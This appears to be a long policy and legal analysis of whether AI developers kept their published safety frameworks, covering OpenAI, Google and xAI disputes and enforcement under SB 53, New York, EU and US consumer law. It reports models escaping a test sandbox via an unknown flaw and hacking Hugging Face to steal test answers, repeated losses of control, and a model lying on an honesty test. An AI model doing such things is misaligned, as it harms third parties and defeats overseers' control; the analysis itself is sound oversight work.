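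The remaining evidence was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated network suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. A careful evaluator could have reached either conclusion, and the evaluator was the company that wanted to release the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" under such policies to declare that a model lacks a dangerous capability, though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it.

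Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's response to the Midas Project's claim that the company had broken its framework, and with it SB 53, by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Even if the rules were unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it in advance.

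OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Mowshowitz pointed out that this answer was inconsistent with how OpenAI had handled cybersecurity. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, so by the same reasoning it should have treated the model as autonomous. I find this persuasive as an argument about policy, but less so as a claim that OpenAI broke its framework, which lists long-range autonomy as a research subject and doesn't define a High level for it.

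Calvin's point about timing is harder to answer. OpenAI published its narrower reading in the same document that announced the model, so outsiders could not have known about it before the release that depended on it. Outsiders are in much the same position when a company reveals a warning score only after the model has passed the test. In this case OpenAI did publish a condition, but its wording was unclear and the company had no reliable way to measure whether the model met it.

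The legal charge also depends on which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but didn't publish it until May. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding document. In the response Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation but didn't deny that the document was binding. The Preparedness Framework is therefore by far the most likely candidate, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed it. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

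### Whether Gemini 3 Deep Think needed new tests

The dispute over Google concerns an earlier step, whether to test a model at all. On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason longer about hard problems. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the dispute was over whether this update did.

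The main account is Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, the group that made the accusation. Google's new Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. According to Gallagher, the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and said that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

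The existing evaluations were probably those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). The framework covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and its approach to misalignment is exploratory.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described it as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series and the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that users had spent seven days with a frontier model whose evaluations Google hadn't published. Google DeepMind's page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* gives the inference some support, because it applies that name to a version from February 2026. But this doesn't prove that the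 spokesperson's first answer was wrong, since the label could refer to a later update that month, or Google could have renamed the mode after 3.1 Pro came out.

Even if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, Google's first answer doesn't settle the matter. The clause, as the Midas Project quotes it, depends on capabilities and performance, and a model can perform much better with more time to reason, even if the underlying network doesn't change. Google called the update "a major upgrade" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and in August 2025 Google DeepMind had published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for an earlier version of the mode. This makes it harder to argue that Deep Think is only a setting on a model that Google has already evaluated.

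The ARC-AGI-2 scores do not settle whether the clause applied. They are reliable, since Google DeepMind took them from the ARC Prize organization, which had verified them. But they compare the new Deep Think with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, and part of the difference presumably comes from the extra reasoning that earlier versions of Deep Think also had. A model can also get much better at abstract puzzles without becoming more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. "Material" could mean material to the risks in the framework, in which case Google could argue that a puzzle score is weak evidence either way.

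Google's second answer is its better defence. The clause calls for evaluations, and Google said it had carried some out. Google may have done everything it promised if these were the framework's early warning tests, compared with its alert thresholds, but it may not have if they were routine checks on harmful answers. Google didn't identify the tests or give their results, and Mowshowitz criticized it for releasing the update with no discussion of safety. I don't think the available evidence shows a breach, but it does show that outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise to test when the company alone decides what counts as a material change and doesn't publish the tests.

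A published evaluation threshold wouldn't have helped here, because the argument was about whether the company had to run the test. A similar dispute arose even where a company had published an exact figure, this time over which models the figure covered. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher objected that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as programming models often do.

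### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which includes tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

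Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a tier in each. But OpenAI says only that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has never defined any tiers for the fourth category, harmful manipulation. It can hardly have broken the law by not assigning a model a tier in that category.

OpenAI is firmer elsewhere in the framework. It says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and that models go through tests before deployment that help show whether they have reached a new tier. OpenAI therefore committed to using tiers in its decisions, at least for the categories that have them. It is less clear whether it promised to publish each model's tier. It says it documents its assessment results in a model report, which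 it equates with the transparency reports required in California, and that it publishes "details" in system cards or other reporting. A tier would be an obvious detail to include, but the text doesn't explicitly require it.

OpenAI may never have assigned the missing tiers, which would be a failure to carry out the assessment it had described. Or it may have assigned them and left them out of the system cards, which would be a failure of disclosure, or perhaps no violation at all if it reported them elsewhere. The system cards don't show which happened, and OpenAI didn't say in its response. It told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

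This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because a reader who knows that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical can infer that it belongs in Tier 3. Readers can match the labels in the same way for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI would have broken its commitment only technically, by using one set of labels instead of another.

A High or Critical label under the Preparedness Framework doesn't show which of the newer framework's loss-of-control tiers fits Astra. The Preparedness Framework sets those levels for AI that speeds up AI research, which covers only part of the subject. It treats models that undermine their safeguards, or that replicate and resist shutdown, as research categories and sets no such levels for them. In the newer framework, a model is in Tier 2 for loss of control if it is broadly equivalent to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection,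 including by systems that monitor its reasoning. In Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so it is difficult to argue that an estimate wasn't practicable. The omission also came at a bad time, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company.

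OpenAI had published a scale for loss of control but didn't say where its models stood on it, so there was no determination to dispute. An evaluation threshold that it kept private would at least have led to a public determination, such as "High", that people could dispute.

The consequences of a missing tier are also unclear. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the framework doesn't list them. OpenAI says only that it tailors mitigations to a model's capability and deployment, and that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Gallagher raises a similar problem with Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document the company published to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She criticizes it for defining risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them. If she is right, critics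 could force either company to publish its tiers and still not learn which safeguards a model must have.

### Astra and the promise to halt development

OpenAI's strongest promise in its Preparedness Framework is to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified standards for safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal.

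Critics first invoked this promise in July 2026, before Astra. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a locked-down test environment, using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, asked specialists whether this met the Critical definition. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model did, and asked whether OpenAI planned to have Critical safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that the definition was met on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold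 worked.

Johnston also saw that OpenAI could dispute this, because the flaws that the models exploited might not amount to "all severity levels", for instance if none of them gave control over the core of a computer's operating system. But that phrase applies only to the first way of reaching Critical. The models had worked over several days with little direction, so to deny that they met the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy wasn't new or that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, and the framework defines neither term.

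OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In September, it presented Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, so it evidently hadn't placed either of the July models there. The incident also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI had justified not applying the misalignment safeguards by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where those safeguards were now that OpenAI's models had clearly shown such autonomy.

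OpenAI eventually said that Astra had reached the threshold, so nobody needed to argue over that question. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and added that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* lists the measures OpenAI had begun to introduce: isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, more monitoring, and sandboxed execution. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet these requirements. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate the model's hacking abilities before deployment.

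OpenAI later paused Astra's training for two weeks and kept a larger training run for a future model on hold while it put new safeguards in place, according to a report by the journalist Alex Heath that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this hold ended on 28 August. OpenAI made the Critical determination on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

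OpenAI did halt some development, but it's hard to say whether it halted everything it had promised to. In the clause, "further development" could mean all work on the model or only training that makes it more capable. It's also unclear whether the duty to halt starts with a firm determination or as soon as the company can't rule the level out. If it starts with the determination, OpenAI could argue that it had already specified the necessary safeguards by 1 September and had nothing left to halt. If it starts earlier, OpenAI would need to show that it had specified them by 7 August, since it kept working on Astra under the new controls after that date. The two-week pause doesn't settle this either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that the company was slowing down because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which is a different reason from the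 one in the clause.

The word "specified" also weakens the halt clause, because OpenAI can end the halt by deciding what a Critical standard requires, even before it has built all of the safeguards. The framework partly makes up for this by separately requiring safeguards during development, a requirement that OpenAI extends to models it forecasts will reach the Critical level.

Outsiders could not compare OpenAI's measures with that standard. The framework's table of safeguards refers readers to an appendix of examples for High models but not for Critical ones, and OpenAI had not published its planned rewrite by early December. The measures from August may well be what OpenAI now regards as a Critical standard, and they may be good. But OpenAI was deciding what the standard required when it already had the model and wanted to release it. That invites the same suspicion as choosing a warning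 score after seeing the test result, even though the capability threshold had been public for more than a year.

It's also unclear whether the promise to halt was still legally binding by then. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its SB 53 framework, repeats the Critical definition almost word for word as Tier 3 but leaves out the instruction to halt development. OpenAI says there that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which gives critics some basis for arguing that the older promise still applies. In July, however, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, five months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by departing from it.

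## Which laws and agencies can enforce a safety framework

The Midas Project relied on California's SB 53 when it accused OpenAI of breaking the law. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the European Union has rules with much larger fines. Elsewhere, enforcing a framework requires older law on deceptive statements, securities and contracts. Most of this law doesn't mention evaluation thresholds, so the effect of an unpublished threshold depends on what a company must write down and what it then says about itself.

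### What SB 53 makes a company write down

The act's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", applying safeguards in response to the results, and reviewing those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use.

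The act requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, which is a weaker duty than listing them. OpenAI can argue that its account of indicative thresholds meets this duty, even though it gives no figures. But the act refers to the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and in practice many of those are test scores. A framework that described its capability thresholds but didn't mention evaluation thresholds would probably omit part of what the act requires. The framework should explain how the company arrives at a threshold like 60, though it wouldn't need to state the number.

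The state could make a more ambitious argument from the act's definition of a framework, which covers "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks and doesn't require a protocol to be public to count. If a company's internal testing manual said that a score of 60 on a hacking test triggers a review, California could argue that the manual is a documented protocol, so the company had to publish it, with any redactions the act allows, and comply with it. The company would reply that the manual is a working document and that the framework is the text on its website. I think the company has the stronger argument, because requiring it to describe its approach would serve little purpose if it also had to publish every protocol in full. But the state's reading isn't absurd, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

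In carrying out the law, California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The act doesn't expressly give any agency the power to write rules on this. Unless the legislature amends it, the answer will probably come from the cases the attorney general brings and how courts decide them.

A company must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The act doesn't require the summary to include the threshold the company compared each result with, so a company can disclose that its model scored 70 and omit that the threshold was 60.

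### Who can enforce SB 53, and for what

California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement that the act forbids, fails to report a serious incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the National Law Review notes that the act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance.

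The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company releases three versions of a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, the state might count one violation or three. Penalties for three violations would total at most $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the act's $500 million revenue cutoff and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

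The rules on false statements can apply to a private threshold even if the duty to publish doesn't. A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with its framework, or about catastrophic risk from its models. Suppose a company has a private warning level of 60 and its model scores 70. If it publishes the 70 without mentioning a threshold, it hasn't said anything false. If it writes in the system card that the model stayed below its internal warning level, the statement is false even if nobody outside the company knew the figure. A claim that the company fixed its levels before testing would also be false if it raised the level to 75 after seeing the score.

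This rule does not apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable ...". If California challenged OpenAI's claim that it complied with SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's sincere belief in its narrower reading of the safeguards table would help only if that belief was also reasonable. The act has no similar exception for a company that departs from its framework in good faith, although a court could treat an honest mistake as less severe when it sets the penalty.

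Companies may change their frameworks and must review them at least once a year. After a "material modification", a large developer has to publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The act doesn't limit how far a company may weaken its promises, and a change can take effect before the public hears of it. If an evaluation threshold never appeared in the framework, raising it probably doesn't modify the framework, unless a court accepts that internal protocols are part of the framework.

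To prove a case about a private threshold, the attorney general would first have to find out what it was. The act's whistleblower protections may help more with this than its publication rules. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are among the people most likely to know the threshold, and a company may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe the company violated the act. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use, but it can't fine anyone.

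Judging whether a company followed its own testing process also takes technical staff. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reported that the California Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding to meet its new duties and expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants.

### Why a company that promises less risks less

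SB 53 holds a company to whatever it has written in its safety framework, which must cover ten subjects. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* describes the act as simply requiring large developers to develop and commit to their own plan. It contrasts this with an earlier California bill that would have let the attorney general sue over a violation of any provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

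A company that makes a more specific public promise therefore takes on more legal risk than an equally careful company that makes a vaguer one. Suppose one company promises in its framework to restrict access to any model that scores above 60 on a named hacking test. Another says in its framework that it considers a range of tests and restricts access where appropriate. Each then releases a model that scored 70 on the hacking test, without restrictions. The first company has almost certainly failed to comply with its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The second can say that it considered the score and judged restrictions inappropriate. The state would then have to show that the company never really considered the score, or that no honest assessment could have reached that conclusion.

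A company can take advantage of this only up to a point. A framework that said almost nothing about thresholds might not count as a compliant document, which is grounds for a penalty. A company that removes an existing promise has to publish a justification, which critics will read. The penalties are also small enough that a company might accept some legal risk for the sake of its reputation. Still, OpenAI's newer framework leaves out the older one's promise to halt development, and Anthropic's compliance framework, according to Gallagher, defines tiers without binding mitigations. Both omissions fit the incentive, but legal risk may not have been the reason for either.

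Ziosi defends leaving so much to the companies on the grounds that they hold much of the relevant expertise, and that a legislature that fixed the tests too early might entrench bad ones. SB 53 therefore leaves developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. This is a sensible way to learn about a fast-changing technology, but it depends on companies making claims that someone can check. An investigator with access to the records can establish that a model scored above 60, but would find it much harder to establish that a company's overall judgment was wrong.

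### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what was in their frameworks. The state could have used that ban to act against a company with a vague framework. The final version dropped the ban and follows SB 53 more closely.

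New York differs from California in two relevant ways. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that repeatedly breaks its promises faces a higher maximum penalty than in California. New York is also setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could press a company to explain its thresholds before anything went wrong, whereas an attorney general usually acts afterwards.

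Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law, and Ziosi says SB 53 inspired both states' laws. To the extent that these laws also enforce promises that companies write for themselves, a company can reduce its legal exposure in all three states by wording the same promise more vaguely.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state's investigation was part of a broader inquiry. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

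IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is for a violation of SB 53, and the state hasn't publicly explained why, as far as the press accounts show. One plausible reason is that SB 53 concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face was far smaller. The Unfair Competition Law also offers more than fines. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face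 Hack* (2026).

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those were one violation, each of the two named OpenAI entities would owe about $200,000. If the court instead counted each time a member of the public received a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. California's courts used that approach in a case over pelvic mesh implants, and Johnson & Johnson's penalties came to about $302 million.

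Part of the case is about what OpenAI told the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested its agents under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that they were escaping. The state can prove this without an evaluation threshold by showing that the assurance was false or likely to mislead. If the court accepts the argument, a company could be liable for a broad promise of safety even if its framework is too vague to breach.

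The investigation also produced a figure that OpenAI had kept private. The count of more than 80 was higher than anything the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports the attorney general's complaint that the company hadn't answered detailed questions. An investigation could also reveal an unpublished evaluation threshold, though perhaps only after a long dispute.

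OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

Private parties may also be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. The California Supreme Court held in 1998 that such a suit can be based on a violation of a statute that private parties can't sue under directly. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalty, but SB 53 doesn't limit remedies under existing law. A customer might therefore argue that violating a safety framework is an unlawful business practice. But the customer would struggle to show a financial loss, since someone who paid for a chatbot usually gets the same chatbot whether or not the company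 ignored a worrying evaluation score.

Other states have similar consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under a deceptive-practices statute that allows up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida's attorney general later asked a court to temporarily halt OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. The Florida and October suits concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, so they are unlikely to settle what a safety framework requires.

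### Whether federal law overrides the states

SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal rule pre-empts, or displaces, it. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute that pre-empted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts so far. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. A White House framework followed in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be pre-empted to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

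A president can use an executive order to direct federal lawyers to sue over a state law, but not to repeal it. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which might have led to the first ruling, but the state rewrote the act before any court decided. SB 53 therefore remained enforceable.

The bill closest to setting a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July. Its original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53's framework duty could easily fall under risk transparency. On 19 November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the bill a federal floor instead, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that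 the full text of this version was not yet public. Under either version, much would depend on how courts compared the federal and state duties.

The bill would also preserve generally applicable law, so California's claims against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law might survive even if the bill displaced SB 53. In that case, the state could still punish deception, but not a simple failure to follow a framework.

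At a panel on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action because three years is "a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reported the industry's case for a single national standard, including what it costs smaller companies to meet different requirements in each state. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form their AI policy would take.

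### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, but gives little detail on how. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that supplies this detail, and a company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

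The safety chapter requires more on thresholds than SB 53 does. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers for the main systemic risks, based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached yet. In its framework, the company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier. When it applies these acceptance criteria, it must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce that risk before going ahead with development or release.

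A company must therefore set its criteria before making the decision they govern. It may update them later but must explain the change to the Commission. This makes it harder to write a standard to fit a finished model, as critics suspected OpenAI of doing with Astra's Critical safeguards.

It's less clear whether "measurable" means that each tier needs a test score. The more natural reading is that the company needs some idea of which results would place a model in a tier, even if it doesn't publish the figure. A signatory could say that a tier is measurable as long as its staff can design tests for it, but evaluators who disagree about OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets" could still place the same model in different tiers. The requirement would also add very little if any description of a capability satisfied it. The Commission receives the framework and a report on each model,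 while the public may get only a summary, so the Commission may see a score that the company hasn't published.

The Code also makes OpenAI's lack of tiers for harmful manipulation more serious. It names manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must address, and appears to require tiers for all four. The qualifications in OpenAI's own framework may excuse the omission in California, but OpenAI can't rely on them in Europe because it didn't write the Code.

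The Code has no penalties of its own. To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company infringed the AI Act, intentionally or through negligence. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way of proving compliance, and the Commission can take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that refused to sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. Vague commitments therefore protect a company less in Europe than in California, because the Act requires it to assess and reduce risk whatever it promised.

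The Commission alone can enforce these duties, and has been able to since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined any company under these rules.

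### Deception, investors and contracts

Where none of these laws applies, the most promising public enforcer in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. It can act against deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone. It has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A safety framework is similar because the company chose what to promise and invited people to rely on it.

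A company's silence about a score is usually not enough to prove deception. The agency would need to show that leaving out the score made a statement misleading, such as a claim that a model had stayed within every internal safety threshold when it had exceeded one. It would also need to show that the claim mattered to customers. A hospital choosing a model for its computer systems might care a lot about hacking tests, but a student paying for essay help probably wouldn't.

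For a first deceptive statement, the Federal Trade Commission can usually obtain an order to stop but no fine. A company that later violates the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have brought a case over a safety framework.

Investors can also sue over false statements under federal securities law, and their damages have no fixed cap. They must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that the statement mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Shareholders of a listed company such as Alphabet or Meta can make their case more easily, because courts can presume that a public share price reflects what the company has said.

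The main obstacle is that courts treat vague assurances as puffery, meaning statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard over its ethics code, which its chief executive had allegedly violated, because such a code states aspirations. A court would probably treat a sentence like "we take safety seriously" the same way. But a federal court let investors proceed with a case against Massey Energy after an explosion killed 29 people at one of its coal mines in 2010. They challenged the accident rates that the company had published along with its general claims about safety.

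A published evaluation threshold is closer to Massey's accident rate than to Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, because an investor can compare a statement like "we restrict any model that scores above 60" with what the company did. This gives companies another legal reason to leave the threshold out of their frameworks, although a specific statement about an unpublished score can still be false.

Customers could get more certainty by writing the framework into their contracts. A bank might require its AI supplier to follow a particular version, disclose the relevant thresholds in confidence, and give notice when a model exceeds one. The bank could then sue for breach even if the thresholds were never published. Standard terms of service rarely include such commitments and tend to limit the company's liability. Even under a negotiated contract, the customer can normally recover only its own losses,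 so its lawsuit would not address the risk to everyone else from a dangerous release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the document as a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". KPBS calls it nonbinding. No agency can fine a company for breaking it, and it doesn't make the companies' private thresholds legal limits.

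A company that falsely told its customers it had kept the accord might still face a deception claim. But the state or the customer would have to show what the promise meant, and courts tend to dismiss phrases like "robust internal controls" as puffery.

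## What prior notice the law requires before a penalty

A company facing a penalty under one of these laws can object that it had no way of knowing what the law required. American courts recognize this objection under the principle of fair notice, which bars the state from punishing anyone under a rule whose meaning they could not have known beforehand. Courts have worked out how much notice is enough in disputes over chemical waste, swearing on television and stolen customer data. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied those rulings to a safety framework, so they apply to frameworks only by analogy.

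### Why people must be able to know the rules

People can obey a rule only if they can find out what it is. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller built a theory of law on this observation in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He told the story of King Rex, who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. Rex writes a code but keeps it secret, using it to decide his subjects' disputes. They object, so he starts each year by deciding the previous year's disputes with the benefit of hindsight. This also fails, because nobody can plan around decisions the king hasn't made yet. When he finally publishes a code, neither ordinary people nor trained lawyers can understand it.

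Fuller derived eight requirements from these failures. Rules must be general, published, clear, consistent, and possible to follow. They must govern future conduct and not change too often, and officials must enforce them as announced. Fuller thought a ruler who failed completely at any one of these had not made law at all. He also thought nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that the state keeps secret or creates only after they have acted.

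Fuller didn't expect lawmakers to meet every requirement perfectly. He warned that replacing an open-ended standard like "good faith" with false precision could do more harm than honest vagueness. He also accepted some retroactive laws. For example, if a marriage is valid only when the certificate carries an official stamp, and the government fails to print any stamps, a later law might validate the unstamped marriages. That law changes the legal effect of past acts, but it protects people who did nothing wrong.

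Fuller knew that most citizens never read the statutes, but he still wanted lawmakers to publish them, partly so that the public could criticize them and check whether officials were following them. The need for a public check readily applies to safety frameworks.

In the United States, the requirement of fair notice comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court explained in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) that people and companies need to know what the law requires so they can act accordingly, and that rules must be precise enough to keep officials from enforcing them arbitrarily.

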